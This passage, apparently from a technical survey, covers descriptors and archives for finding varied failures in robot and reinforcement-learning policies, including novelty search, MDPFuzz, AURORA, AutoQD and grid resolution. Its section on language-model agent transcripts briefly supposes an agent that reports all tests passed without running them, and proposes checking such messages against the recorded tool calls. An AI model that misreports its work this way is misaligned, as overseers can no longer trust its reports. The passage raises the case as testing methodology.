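Gomes, Mariano and Christensen tried a compromise in 2014. The experimenter lists the objects in the task and their properties, such as robots with positions and energy levels, and a program derives features from the list, including the average distance between groups of objects. The descriptor contains each feature's mean over the run and its final value, plus the length of the run, so ten features give 21 numbers and thirteen give 27.

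Gomes and colleagues tested these descriptors on the charging task, a task in which a group of robots had to escape through a closing gate, and a chase in which three predators had to catch one prey. They ran each method 20 times per task. Task-specific descriptors led to slightly better scores in the gate task (p = 0.013) and the charging task (p = 0.025), but the researchers saw no clear difference when they watched the best controllers. All the searches that rewarded novelty beat a search for the highest score alone.

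These studies support using generic summaries to guide exploration, but they give little evidence about sorting failures, because they judged each measure by the best controller it led to, not by whether runs with the same fault got similar descriptors. Generic summaries are also too long for a grid. In the charging task, 50 windows with 14 sensor values each give 700 numbers, not counting the motors. Gomes and colleagues name another of their main drawbacks, which is that they are hard to interpret. An engineer can act on "the robot was close to the wall for half the run" but not on the average of one sensor in the 37th window.

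An experimenter may not have to choose among several measures. *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances* proposes using them all, either by averaging the distances or by switching between them at random during the search. Switching takes less computation because it doesn't require calculating every distance each time.

### When extra features lead the search astray

Adding features to a summary can distinguish more episodes, but it can also give the search more ways to be novel without reaching anything useful. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) tested this on the charging task. Its simple descriptor had two features directly related to the score, and its extended descriptor added the robots' average movement and average distance from the station. With the extended descriptor, novelty search could produce many new values of movement and distance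 without any robot surviving, and it often failed to find controllers that solved the task.

Gomes and Christensen later used much the same four features as their task-specific measure, and it did best in the charging task. The results probably differ because their search also rewarded success. MAP-Elites also uses a score, so it probably tolerates irrelevant features better than novelty search does.

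Gomes and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of irrelevant features automatically. They gave each feature a weight based on its mutual information with the score, which measures how much knowing one tells about the other. Four quantities appear in their results both as a final value and as a mean:

| Task and quantity | Final value | Mean over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: whether the gate is closing | 2.37 | 1.39 |
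| Gate: number of robots still inside | 1.85 | 1.43 |
| Charging: energy of the robots | 1.12 | 1.58 |
| Chase: distance between predators and prey | 1.47 | 0.98 |

For energy, the mean is more informative about the score than the final value, while for the other three the final value is more informative. Much of this pattern arises because the weights partly recover the quantities used to define the scores. The score in the charging task includes the robots' mean energy, and the score for an unsuccessful chase includes the final distance to the prey.

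A tester should be careful about choosing axes this way, because features that predict the failure score make the archive sort failures by severity, with the problems described for axes tied to the score. The weighting itself significantly improved the results only in the charging task and made no significant difference in the other two.

### Episodes of different lengths

A failure often ends an episode early, so tests produce trajectories of very different lengths. Averages and visit frequencies can be computed for a run of any length, but a ten-step run and a thousand-step run can have the same value. Event counts tend to grow with run length. Three near-collisions in 100 steps are a worse sign than three in 1,000, so the tester has to choose whether to use the count or the rate.

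Methods that compare episodes step by step need episodes of equal length. Gomes and Christensen say that their averages over time windows don't apply to tasks whose length varies. A common workaround is to pad the shorter sequence with zeros, as Bartlett and colleagues did before clustering trajectories. In the lane example, this can make a crash look like good driving. Suppose the robot is at +1 for two steps and then hits a wall. Padded to five steps, the sequence is +1, +1, 0, 0, 0. The mean offset drops from 1 to 0.4, and the final offset is 0, as if the robot had returned to the center of the lane.

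Repeating the last real value avoids the false return to the center, but it makes the crash look like a long drive at a constant offset. Another option is to divide each episode into the same number of equal parts, as the direction descriptor for the maze robots in *Quality Diversity* does. This makes the episodes comparable but hides their speed, since one fifth of an episode may last two seconds in a short run and two minutes in a long one.

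Gomes and colleagues include the length of the run as a separate number, so the other features don't have to represent it. In an archive, a length axis would separate early crashes from late ones. It could also split one defect across several cells, for example if the same late braking causes a crash after 10 meters in one building and after 50 in another.

### Moments that disappear in an average

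The events that decide whether an episode fails may last only a few steps. Suppose the delivery robot drives for 2,000 steps and swerves 1 m off its lane during the last five, just before it hits a door frame. The swerve adds only 5/2,000 × 1 m = 2.5 mm to the average distance from the lane. A run in which a slightly rough floor keeps the robot 1 cm off center throughout would have a higher average, 1 cm, although nothing went wrong.

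Visit counts can lose the same moment completely. Gomes and Christensen deleted every state in which the robots spent less than 1 percent of the time, because the robots spent on average 99 percent of the time in 10 percent of the states they visited. This made the search for good controllers more efficient and hardly affected the description of typical behavior. But for one robot in a run of 2,500 steps, the threshold is 25 steps, or 2.5 seconds, and a collision can easily be shorter than that.

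Using the highest or lowest value instead of the average preserves a brief extreme. In the example, the largest offset stays 1 m however long the run is. But this maximum doesn't show whether the robot swerved just before the crash or recovered from a swerve ten minutes earlier.

A tester can preserve the timing too by measuring behavior relative to an event. If the failure happens at step t*, the average of a quantity g over the last k steps is:

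b = (1/k) · Σ g(sₜ), for t = t* − k + 1 … t*

With k = 20, the five-step swerve makes up 25% of the window instead of 0.25% of the episode, and the average offset is at least 25 cm. Setting k = 1 keeps only the state at the event. The Lunar Lander axes use the first contact with the ground as the event, rather than the failure.

Such a descriptor can come close to a cause. Suppose the tester of the delivery robot measures how long before impact it starts to brake. In the late-braking crashes E1 and E3, it brakes a fraction of a second before impact. In the glass-door crashes E2 and E4, it never brakes, because it doesn't recognize the door as an obstacle. E5 and E6 have no impact and get a cell of their own. The archive would have three cells with one defect in each, and it would keep E3, E2 and E5. But this axis works so well because we already know the causes in this example. A real tester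 would probably think of it only after replaying some crashes.

An episode that passes has no moment of failure, so if the failures are crashes, the tester can instead use the moment when the robot comes closest to an obstacle. Every episode has such a moment, and in a crash it is the moment of impact.

The length of the window also matters. If the robot takes a wrong turn and gets stuck in a dead end a thousand steps later, the last 20 steps show only a robot standing still. Many different mistakes could end that way, and a short window would merge them. A longer window may include the wrong turn but will again dilute it. Recording the first step at which the robot leaves its planned route would work better, if the tester can define that route.

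### Does it help to reward unfamiliar sequences?

Instead of choosing a summary, a tester could reward any sequence of states that differs from earlier ones. MDPFuzz tries to do this. It keeps a pool of scenarios to mutate, and a new scenario can join the pool for either of two reasons: its reward is lower than that of the scenario it came from, or its state sequence is unfamiliar. MDPFuzz measures familiarity with an estimated density:

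d = p(s₀) · Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ), for t = 0 … M − 2

Here s₀ is the first of M states. The factor p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ) estimates how typical it is for state sₜ₊₁ to follow state sₜ. One statistical model estimates the density of single states and another estimates the density of pairs of consecutive states, both from the episodes run so far. A sequence counts as unfamiliar if d is below a threshold, which was 0.01 in the main experiments.

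*MDPFuzz* (2021) reports that this guidance helped its fuzzer find crashes in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. After the first four hours, the fuzzer found hardly any new crashes without the guidance, but with it found 37 more in the next eight hours.

Mazouni and colleagues could not confirm the benefit. They compared MDPFuzz with an ablated version that lacked the familiarity models. They first ran the original code, with several bugs fixed, on the four original tasks. The ablated version found more failures in all but CARLA, a driving simulator.

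This was partly because the ablated version doesn't compute familiarity, so it can run more tests per hour. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the original evaluation removed this advantage by having the baseline compute the familiarity values without using them.

They then wrote both fuzzers from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests per run on the original tasks and three new ones. The ablated version found at least as many failures on all seven tasks, but the difference was large only in ACAS Xu, where it found 175 percent more, and CARLA, with 33 percent more. Speed can't explain these gaps, because both fuzzers ran the same number of tests. They also tried 20 combinations of settings for the familiarity models, and none justified using them.

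The formula may be part of the problem. Mazouni and colleagues observed that most values of d were close to zero or infinity, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. A product of many factors tends to behave this way. If each factor is 0.9, the product over 1,000 steps is about 10⁻⁴⁶, and if each is 1.1, it is about 10⁴¹. The factors can exceed 1 because densities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. The original code capped each factor at 1, so every additional step could only lower d or leave it unchanged, and a long episode could look unfamiliar simply because of its length.

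The replication counts failures without sorting them into kinds, so unfamiliar sequences may still lead to more varied failures. In the earlier comparison on the lander, the walker and the taxi, MDPFuzz found fewer failures on the taxi task but produced more widely spread final states. The replication also tested only one measure of familiarity, but it does show that unfamiliarity alone is not a reliable guide to failures. A state sequence can be new in many harmless ways, such as following a different route through an empty corridor, and exploring them uses up tests. A tester who rewards novelty therefore has to choose which differences should count, which again means choosing a descriptor.

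### Transcripts of language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by writing text and calling tools, such as a web browser or a file editor. Its trajectory is a transcript of messages, tool calls and results. None of the comparisons above tested such agents, but the same kinds of summary apply to them, with similar weaknesses.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. In one episode, it reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and reports that it has finished. In another, it runs the tests, reads the code, edits it and reports that it has finished. Both transcripts contain one call to read, one to edit and one to test, so counts of tool calls can't separate them. But the order of the calls differs, and in the second episode the agent never tested its fix. An axis for "tests run after the last edit" would separate the two episodes, much as changes of side separated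 B from C.

Averages can also hide decisive moments in a transcript. If one command out of 300 deletes the wrong folder, the share of each type of command barely changes. A descriptor based on that event could record which tool the agent used just before the first irreversible change, or how many steps it then took to notice the damage.

Simple counts miss much of what matters in a transcript because they don't measure what the text means. A person or another language model can read each transcript and assign it to a category, such as "misunderstood the task" or "stopped too early". Each category can then be one row of cells in the grid. But if two readers disagree about a transcript, its cell depends on who read it.

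Cohen's kappa measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement pₒ is the share of transcripts that both readers label the same way, and pₑ is the share expected to match if each reader assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two readers sort 100 failed transcripts into two categories. Each puts 70 in the first and 30 in the second, and they agree on 80. Then pₒ = 0.80 and pₑ = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. The other 20 failures would land in a different cell depending on which reader labeled them.

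High agreement between readers doesn't guarantee correct labels. If an agent writes that all tests passed but never ran them, two readers who rely on its final message can both put the episode in the wrong category. Checking the message against the recorded tool calls would catch this error.

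## Can descriptors be learned instead of designed by hand?

All the summaries described so far require a person to choose what to measure. With a learned descriptor, a trained model compresses the recording of an episode into a few numbers. The tester still chooses what to record and what the model trains on, but doesn't define the axes.

Most of these methods come from robotics and search for policies, not failures. Their experiments measure how varied the discovered behaviors are, not whether failures with the same cause get similar descriptors, so the results only partly apply to failure search.

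### AURORA: an encoder that trains on the archive

Cully (2019), in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors*, used the search itself to produce training data for the descriptor. His method, AURORA, works as follows:

1. It runs some random candidates and stores their sensor data, such as camera images or positions over time.
2. It trains a model to compress each recording, for example to two numbers.
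3. It uses these two numbers as the descriptor while it mutates, tests and files new candidates.
4. After a set number of iterations, it retrains the model on the recordings of everything in the archive.
5. It recomputes all the stored descriptors, files the candidates again and returns to step 3.

Cully tried two kinds of model. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the recordings vary most and describes each recording by its position along them. An auto-encoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder E compresses a recording x, and the decoder D tries to rebuild x from the result. Training minimizes the reconstruction error:

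error(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖

The descriptor is E(x). The training signal is only how well the decoder rebuilds the recording, so it doesn't depend on whether the episode passed or failed.

Cully tested AURORA on a robot that threw a projectile and another that pushed a puck, which could bounce off four walls. AURORA's collections were at least as diverse as those from hand-made descriptors. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) added a maze and a six-legged robot, where each recording was a 64-by-64-pixel color image, or 12,288 numbers. There, AURORA performed about as well as searches with hand-made descriptors, and its collections varied in more features.

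In the puck task, the extra variety can come from differences in the puck's path. The hand-made descriptor was the puck's final position, whereas AURORA received 50 positions along the path. A direct shot into a corner and one that gets there after three bounces have the same hand-made descriptor, but the learned descriptor can separate them. A failure archive could likewise separate two robots that got stuck in the same corner by different routes.

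The learned space can have a different scale in each run and after each retraining, so Grillotti and Cully use an archive without a grid. A candidate enters if its distance from the nearest stored descriptor exceeds a threshold d, which they adjust continually:

d ← d × (1 + K · (N − N*))

N is the current size of the archive, N* is the desired size, and K is a small constant. If the archive grows larger than N*, d rises and fewer candidates enter it.

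### Cells that follow the data

Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis (2025), in *Vector Quantized-Elites*, learn the cells along with the descriptor. Their encoder trains together with a codebook, which is a list of points c₁, c₂, … in the compressed space. Each episode belongs to the cell of the nearest point:

cell(x) = arg min ‖E(x) − cᵢ‖², over all i

Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[E(x)] − c‖² + β · ‖E(x) − sg[c]‖²

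Here c is the nearest codebook point, x̂ is the recording that the decoder rebuilds from c, and β is a weight. The operator sg holds its argument constant during a training step, so the middle term moves the codebook point toward the episode's descriptor, and the last term moves the descriptor toward the codebook point.

Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to reach as many places as possible. In an open area, MAP-Elites with the robot's position as its axes had the best QD-score, and the learned cells reached nearly the same coverage. In an L-shaped area, the learned cells led to much higher coverage and the best QD-score. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis explain that drawing a grid in which the robot can reach every cell requires knowing the layout. A designer with that knowledge could have drawn a better grid.

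One team could not reproduce AURORA's published results on a similar task, even with the original settings and after contacting its developers. AURORA became competitive only after the team confined the learned space to a fixed range and, early in the search, let new solutions replace old ones regardless of score. AURORA may therefore need more tuning than its own papers suggest.

A tester rarely knows in advance which outcomes a policy can reach, so cells that follow the data are convenient. But they make coverage less informative, because the codebook points lie near outcomes that episodes have already produced. An outcome that the search never produced may have no cell to be counted as empty.

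### Adding a task or human judgments

An encoder trained only to rebuild recordings has no information about which differences are important. Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, added some in RUDA, an extension of AURORA. From time to time, a separate program uses the archive to solve a task, and RUDA stores the solutions it used in a buffer. It then gives each new candidate i a relevance r(i) and stretches its distances accordingly:

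r(i) = 1 / (mean distance from i to its k nearest solutions in the buffer)

distance(i, x) = r(i) · ‖bᵢ − bₓ‖

Here bᵢ and bₓ are the learned descriptors of the candidate and of a stored solution x. Suppose a candidate must be at least 0.2 from the nearest stored solution to enter, and two candidates are each 0.3 away. The first has a mean distance of 0.5 from the buffer, so its relevance is 2, its distance becomes 0.6, and it enters. The second has a mean distance of 4, so its relevance is 0.25, its distance becomes 0.075, and it counts as a near-copy.

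Grillotti and Cully tested RUDA on a six-legged robot that had to reach random targets, move forward quickly or perform half-rolls. The searches that used hand-designed descriptors needed a different one for each task. For reaching targets it was the robot's final position, for moving forward it was the share of time each leg touched the ground, and for half-rolls it was two body angles. Grillotti and Cully report that RUDA's collections were diverse and well suited to each task.

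A tester could fill the buffer with confirmed failures. The archive would then have more room for variations of known failures, but a new kind of failure far from all of them would be less likely to enter it.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, train the descriptor on judgments of similarity. A person looks at solution 1 and decides whether solution 2 or solution 3 is more like it. If the answer is solution 2, training minimizes:

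L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

The z values are the learned descriptors, D is the distance between them, and m is a margin. If the margin is 1 and solution 1 is 2 away from solution 2 and 2.5 away from solution 3, the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches 0 once solution 3 is at least 1 farther from solution 1 than solution 2 is. The search then runs for a while, collects new judgments about the solutions it has found, and retrains.

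Ding and colleagues compared this method with AURORA and with hand-made descriptors on a robot arm and in a maze. They measured coverage on a hand-made grid of positions, counting either every solution found during the search or only those left in the final archive:

| Task | Descriptor | Coverage, all solutions | Coverage, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | AURORA, trained once | 56.2% | 20.3% |
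| | AURORA, retrained | 63.2% | 18.9% |
| | Similarity judgments, trained once | 62.7% | 34.1% |
| | Similarity judgments, retrained | 77.3% | 59.9% |
| | Hand-made | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Maze | AURORA, trained once | 38.1% | 23.0% |
| | AURORA, retrained | 46.7% | 22.8% |
| | Similarity judgments, trained once | 37.9% | 24.4% |
| | Similarity judgments, retrained | 51.3% | 27.2% |
| | Hand-made | 52.7% | 52.6% |

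(The AURORA rows are for the auto-encoder.)

Over the whole search, the learned descriptor, with retrained similarity judgments, came close to the hand-made one. But its final archive in the maze covered only about half as much of the grid, because it had merged solutions that ended in different places. Such merging matters more in testing, because the tester reads the archive.

In the two robot tasks, Ding and colleagues computed the judgments from the same positions that define the hand-made grid, without asking people. These tasks therefore show that a model can recover a known descriptor from comparisons, but not that people's judgments reveal a better one. Their third task, generating images from text, used a model trained on real human judgments. In a blind study, participants rated the resulting sets as more diverse in 66.7 percent of answers, and chose images picked only for how well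 they matched the text in 24.8 percent. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also trains a descriptor on human answers and reports that it fits people's requirements much better than one learned from the data alone.

For failure search, an engineer could watch three failures and decide which two look like the same defect. These judgments would add information about causes to the descriptor without anyone writing a formula. Ding and colleagues found that the QD-score rose with the model's accuracy on judgments held back from training, so a tester can use that accuracy to check whether more judgments are needed. But engineers can only judge what they see, and the robot arm's single faulty cost term produced two failures that looked quite different.

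### AutoQD: embedding the states an agent visits

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start from the occupancy measure, which describes how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there. Theirs is discounted, so a visit at step t counts in proportion to γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. A robot has too many possible states to list, so AutoQD represents each visit by D waves with random directions and offsets:

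φ(s, a) = √(2/D) · [cos(w₁ · (s, a) + u₁), …, cos(w_D · (s, a) + u_D)]

Here (s, a) is the state and action as one list of numbers, and the w and u values are random but stay fixed. Similar visits produce similar values of φ. AutoQD then averages φ over n runs:

ψ = (1/n) · Σⱼ (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · φ(sₜ, aₜ), where s and a come from run j

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two such averages approximates the maximum mean discrepancy between the occupancy measures. This discrepancy is a standard distance between probability distributions, and with the kernel they use, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The approximation improves with more runs and more waves.

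This average needs no training, but it has too many dimensions for a grid. AutoQD therefore reduces it to a few axes with a version of PCA that gives more weight to higher-scoring policies, and recalculates the axes as the archive grows.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with hand-made descriptors and AURORA on six simulated robots, with three runs each. They computed the QD-score on the hand-made grid and also a quality-weighted Vendi score, which multiplies the average quality by an estimate of how many truly different policies the collection contains:

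| Robot | QD-score (in 10,000s): AutoQD, hand-made, AURORA | Weighted Vendi score: AutoQD, hand-made, AURORA |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4, 182.6, 5.6 | 60.2, 39.4, 0.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8, 24.9, 11.4 | 1.4, 2.1, 2.4 |
| Hopper | 1.8, 1.2, 1.1 | 1.9, 1.4, 0.7 |
| Swimmer | 21.3, 11.1, 8.1 | 6.0, 3.2, 3.1 |
| Walker2d | 18.4, 11.4, 7.7 | 7.2, 9.1, 1.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1, 1.8, 3.0 | 5.2, 0.8, 1.1 |

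AutoQD had the highest QD-score on all six robots, even though the grid for that score used the hand-made axes. This result is stronger evidence than the Vendi scores, which compare policies with the same kind of embedding that AutoQD uses. Even so, AutoQD lost on the weighted Vendi score for HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

### Does AutoQD's argument hold when the policy is fixed?

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis justify their choice with a known result: within one fully observable environment, each policy has its own occupancy measure. The policy can be recovered by division:

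π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), summed over all actions a′

Two policies with the same occupancy measure ρ therefore act alike in every state they visit.

In testing, this calculation gives the same answer for every scenario, because the policy doesn't change. If the recorded state includes everything the policy sees, the actions add no information, and two scenarios can differ only in which states the agent visits and how often.

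Whether the occupancy measure identifies the scenario depends on what the tester varies. Suppose only the starting state changes and the physics stay the same. The probability μ(s) of starting in state s then follows from the occupancy measure:

(1 − γ) · μ(s) = ρ(s) − γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · ρ(s′, a′), summed over all s′ and a′

Here ρ(s) is the occupancy of state s summed over all actions, and P is the probability of moving to s from s′ after action a′. Scenarios with different starting states therefore always have different occupancy measures. The match is again one-to-one, but it identifies where the episode began, not what the policy did wrong.

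If the scenarios also change the floor, the walls or the behavior of other actors, P changes too, and the match can fail. Two scenarios that differ only in a door the robot never approaches can have identical occupancy measures. Merging them does no harm, since the robot behaves the same way in both. The lane-following runs B and C are a more serious case, because they visit the same offsets equally often but in a different order. Within one environment, the occupancy measure also determines how often each move from state to state occurs. This no longer holds when the floors differ, so different sequences can have the same occupancy measure.

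AutoQD's discount separates B and C slightly because earlier steps count more. With γ = 0.99, the share of weight on the left of the lane is 40.4 percent in B and 40.6 percent in C, and this difference is hardly enough to put them in different cells. The discount also suppresses late failures, because in a long episode with the same γ, the steps after the 500th together have less than 1 percent of the weight.

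The proof about distances doesn't depend on where the two occupancy measures come from, so AutoQD still measures how much the visited states and actions differ between scenarios. For testing, it is a generic summary of visited states and actions, with the usual weaknesses, not a complete description of behavior. AutoQD also needs many runs per scenario if chance has a large effect. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis changed friction and body mass in one experiment, but only to see which of the collected policies still worked.

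### Encoders trained on other data

A tester can also use an encoder already trained for another purpose. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, searched for strategies in games between two sides and used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, as the encoder. They filmed each match, encoded 10 frames as 256 numbers each, and joined these into a descriptor of 2,560 numbers. They compared matches by the angle between their descriptors (cosine similarity) because ordinary distances become less informative in so many dimensions.

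As in testing, each candidate plays against fixed opponents, but after each generation the method switches sides and evolves the opponents. It found better solutions than a search that evolves only one side, but covered less of the space. That comparison measures the effect of switching sides rather than the effect of CLIP. In a battle game, Anne and colleagues also compared their method with a version that doesn't use CLIP, and concluded that the video descriptor is useful. This supports using CLIP when no good hand-made axes exist, but it doesn't show that CLIP can replace well-chosen ones.

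CLIP doesn't change during the search, so every match keeps its descriptor. But ten frames from a delivery of 2,000 steps are 200 steps apart, so a five-step swerve would usually fall between them. Even if a frame caught it, CLIP was trained on captioned images, which doesn't ensure that a wheel 5 cm too far to the left gets a distinctive descriptor.

Other projects use pretrained models to change how the search produces candidates. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, for example, searches the internal space of a model that generates policies, but sorts the candidates with the existing descriptor.

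### Large variations and rare failures

PCA and auto-encoders keep whatever reduces the reconstruction error most, which is usually whatever varies most. Suppose the delivery robot can stop anywhere along a 20 m corridor, and the distance at which it starts to brake varies between 0 and 0.5 m. If both are spread evenly over their ranges, the stopping place has 1,600 times the variance of the braking distance. PCA limited to one axis would keep the stopping place and discard the braking distance, which would have revealed late braking. Rescaling would give both quantities equal weight, but it would give the same weight to irrelevant ones such as lamp brightness.

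AutoQD had a similar problem with Walker2d. According to Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, its axes gave too much weight to the foot joints and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. With HalfCheetah, it collected many slow ways of sliding forward. AutoQD already gave more weight to high-scoring policies, so weighting by score can at best reduce the problem. In a failure archive, the same weighting would give more weight to differences between severe failures than to those between mild ones, such as the robot's endless loops.

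Of the remedies, the similarity judgments used by Ding and colleagues have the best evidence, since they raised coverage above AURORA's in both robot tasks. But those judgments came from the same quantity that the evaluation measured, so a tester who doesn't yet know which quantity matters can't count on the same gain.

Rare failures are hard to represent for a related reason. If 1 percent of the training recordings are failures, and the model reconstructs them with ten times the error of normal runs, they still contribute only about 9 percent of the total error. Training therefore mostly improves the reconstruction of normal runs. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis add that before training has settled, new kinds of solution lie outside what the encoder has seen, so their descriptors are probably unreliable. In a failure search, this would most affect the first examples of a new failure.

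Training on the archive instead of all episodes should help, because the archive limits near-copies and favors high failure scores. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis also had to remove near-duplicate images from their training data, because the robot filled only a small part of each image and early solutions were too similar. They judged similarity by how much the robot's pixels overlapped. This filter could delete a rare failure in which the robot stands in a familiar place but holds the parcel upside down.

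Grillotti and Cully also tested a version of AURORA that prefers parents with a high reconstruction error. The idea is that episodes the model reconstructs poorly are probably unusual. A tester could use this error to pick episodes for inspection, but an unusual wall color might raise it as much as an unusual mistake by the agent.

### When retraining moves old failures

Regular retraining lets the encoder take new behaviors into account. In the experiments of Ding and colleagues, retraining raised AURORA's coverage over the whole search from 56 to 63 percent for the arm and from 38 to 47 percent in the maze. It hardly changed the coverage of AURORA's final archives, so most of the extra coverage was lost by the end of the search.

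Retraining changes every descriptor, including those of solutions already in the archive. Cully found that solutions with different descriptors often moved close together, and AURORA then kept only the better one. The collection often shrank after an update and grew back as the search found new behaviors. In a failure archive, if the robot's late-braking crash E1 moves next to the glass-door crash E2, the archive drops E1, which has the lower score, and the tester may lose the only example of late braking.

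Cully retrained the model less and less often, because a robot is likely to meet most of its unfamiliar sensor data early in the search. Over 5,000 batches, he updated it after batches 0, 50, 150, 350, 750, 1,550 and 3,150. Old elites therefore also move less often late in the search. In the L-shaped area, Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis found that updating after every iteration, with one pass through the data each time, gave worse results. Updating every 100 iterations with 100 passes worked about as well as their standard setting of every 5 iterations with 10 passes, but took more memory because the recordings piled up between updates.

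None of these schedules recovers a failure that has dropped out of the archive, but a tester who logged every failure can reassign them all to cells with the final encoder. To compare the robot before and after a repair, the tester has to use the same frozen encoder for both versions. Otherwise, a failure may change cells only because the encoder changed.

### Axes without names

A learned axis has no unit or label, so a reader can't tell from coordinates like (0.3, −0.7) alone what kind of failure a cell holds. The axes may also mean different things in two runs of the same search. Ding and colleagues found that both AURORA and their own method learned a rotated map of the maze. The map preserved the robot's position, but neither axis had to match left–right or up–down.

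After descriptors have been learned, testers can try to interpret them by comparing their values with known quantities. Grillotti and Cully found that AURORA's descriptors correlated with the robot's true states. Ding and colleagues sorted pictures of bears by their learned axes and saw the bears get smaller along one axis and the landscape change from rocky to green along the other. But people easily find patterns in a handful of pictures, and an axis that correlates with a known quantity may also depend on something else.

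An encoder can also have named outputs from the start. Grillotti and Cully describe an earlier system, Innovation Engines, that used an image classifier's labels as its descriptor. The labels are easy to read, but a classifier whose labels cover animals and vehicles has none for late braking.

The simplest remedy is to search with the learned descriptor but sort the results on hand-made axes. The robotics studies already do this when they measure coverage on a hand-made grid. The cells are then readable, but the tester again has to choose what the axes measure.

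### A panel of 15 policies instead of an encoder

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) describes each test by how a panel of trained policies reacts to it, a descriptor that is neither learned nor designed for one task. The paper's method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, looks for tests that reveal common weaknesses in any policy for a game.

A test is a game state together with a key that fixes all chance events. Each of the 15 policies plays from that state and fails if its game ends within ten steps. The difficulty of the test is the share of policies that fail, unless all of them do:

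difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail) / 15, or 0 if all 15 fail

A test that 12 policies fail scores 0.8. One that all 15 fail scores 0 because it might be impossible to pass.

The archive keeps the most difficult test in each cell of a grid with two axes. One is the variance between the observations that the policies encounter, which is high if they end up in different situations. The other is their confidence at the start, measured by the average entropy of their action choices:

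H = −Σ p(a) · log p(a), summed over all actions a

H is 0 when a policy puts all its probability on one action, and log 3, or about 1.1, when it splits the probability equally among three. Neither axis requires knowledge of the game.

Betten and colleagues compared this archive with the 2,500 most difficult tests, chosen without regard to variety. They ran both sets on 20 other policies in four simplified Atari games and counted the unique observations per test:

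| Game | 2,500 most difficult tests | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.9 |

The archive led to more varied observations in three of the four games, including a 13-fold increase in Space Invaders, but slightly less varied ones in Breakout. Betten and colleagues suggest that the axes may not suit Breakout, or that its hardest tests were already varied. Breakout is also the simplest game, with three actions and no chance events, which may limit the possible variety.

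Part of the gain could come from longer games. An agent that loses after two steps has little time to encounter anything new, so a set with more survivable tests would produce more observations even if its failures were no more varied. But a result from Asterix suggests that the archive's tests are also more varied. A single policy accounted for 91 percent of all passes on the most difficult tests, because most of those tests were one kind of situation that this policy could handle. Passes on the archive's tests were spread almost evenly over the 20 policies.

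Each test with the panel takes 15 simulations, and the tester needs 15 good policies that behave differently. Saved copies from one training run, like most of the reference policies in the football study, would be easier to obtain but may share the same mistakes.

If the panel stays the same, a test keeps its cell when developers retrain the policy being tested. But that policy's own behavior then doesn't affect the cell. If the policy brakes too late in one test and misreads a door in another, the two tests still compete for the same cell whenever the panel's confidence and disagreement are the same for both.

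## How fine should the archive be, and how many axes can it have?

After choosing what the axes measure, the tester still has to decide how many to use and how finely to divide them. In a regular grid, each axis has its own intervals, and every combination of intervals is a cell. With nᵢ intervals on axis i, the total is:

cells = n₁ × n₂ × … × n_d

Dividing each axis into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two axes, 1,000 for three and a million for six. A search with 5,000 tests could fill at most 0.5 percent of the million cells.

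### Cells and test budgets

Most of the failure searches described so far used two or three axes, and they had few tests per cell:

| Task | Grid | Cells | Tests per run | Tests per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, walker and taxi | 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Arm and bottles, distance and deviation | 25 × 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Package task, mixed axes | 27 × 65 | 1,755 | 10,000 | 5.7 |
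| Football | 160 × 51 | 8,160 | 5,000 | 0.6 |

In the football study, as Samvelyan and colleagues describe it, each iteration tries one new position, so 5,000 iterations could not reach every cell by mutation. The random positions used to start the search have to fill many of the cells.

Searches can use much finer grids when each evaluation takes little compute. In one experiment, Mouret and Clune evaluated about 20 million small neural networks for a grid that ended with 512 × 512 cells, which is about 76 evaluations per cell.

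If a tester has T tests and wants an average of r per cell, the number of intervals on each of d axes is:

n = (T / r)^(1/d)

With 5,000 tests and two per cell, the archive can have 2,500 cells. That allows 50 intervals per axis for two axes, 13 for three, 7 for four and 3 for six. A six-axis archive could therefore distinguish only low, medium and high values on each axis.

Another option is to make several small maps. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier of handwritten digits and a simulated self-driving car. It used more than two features for each but searched with two at a time, mainly to keep the maps readable. Six features make 15 pairs. With ten bins per feature, the 15 maps have 1,500 cells in total, while a single map of all six features would have a million. But a mild failure that needs a particular combination of three features may be left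 out of every map because a worse failure takes its cell in each one.

### The robot's six failures at five resolutions

The delivery robot's six failures show what cell size does to an archive. Suppose the axis is corridor width from 0.85 to 2.05 m, and the tester divides it into equal cells:

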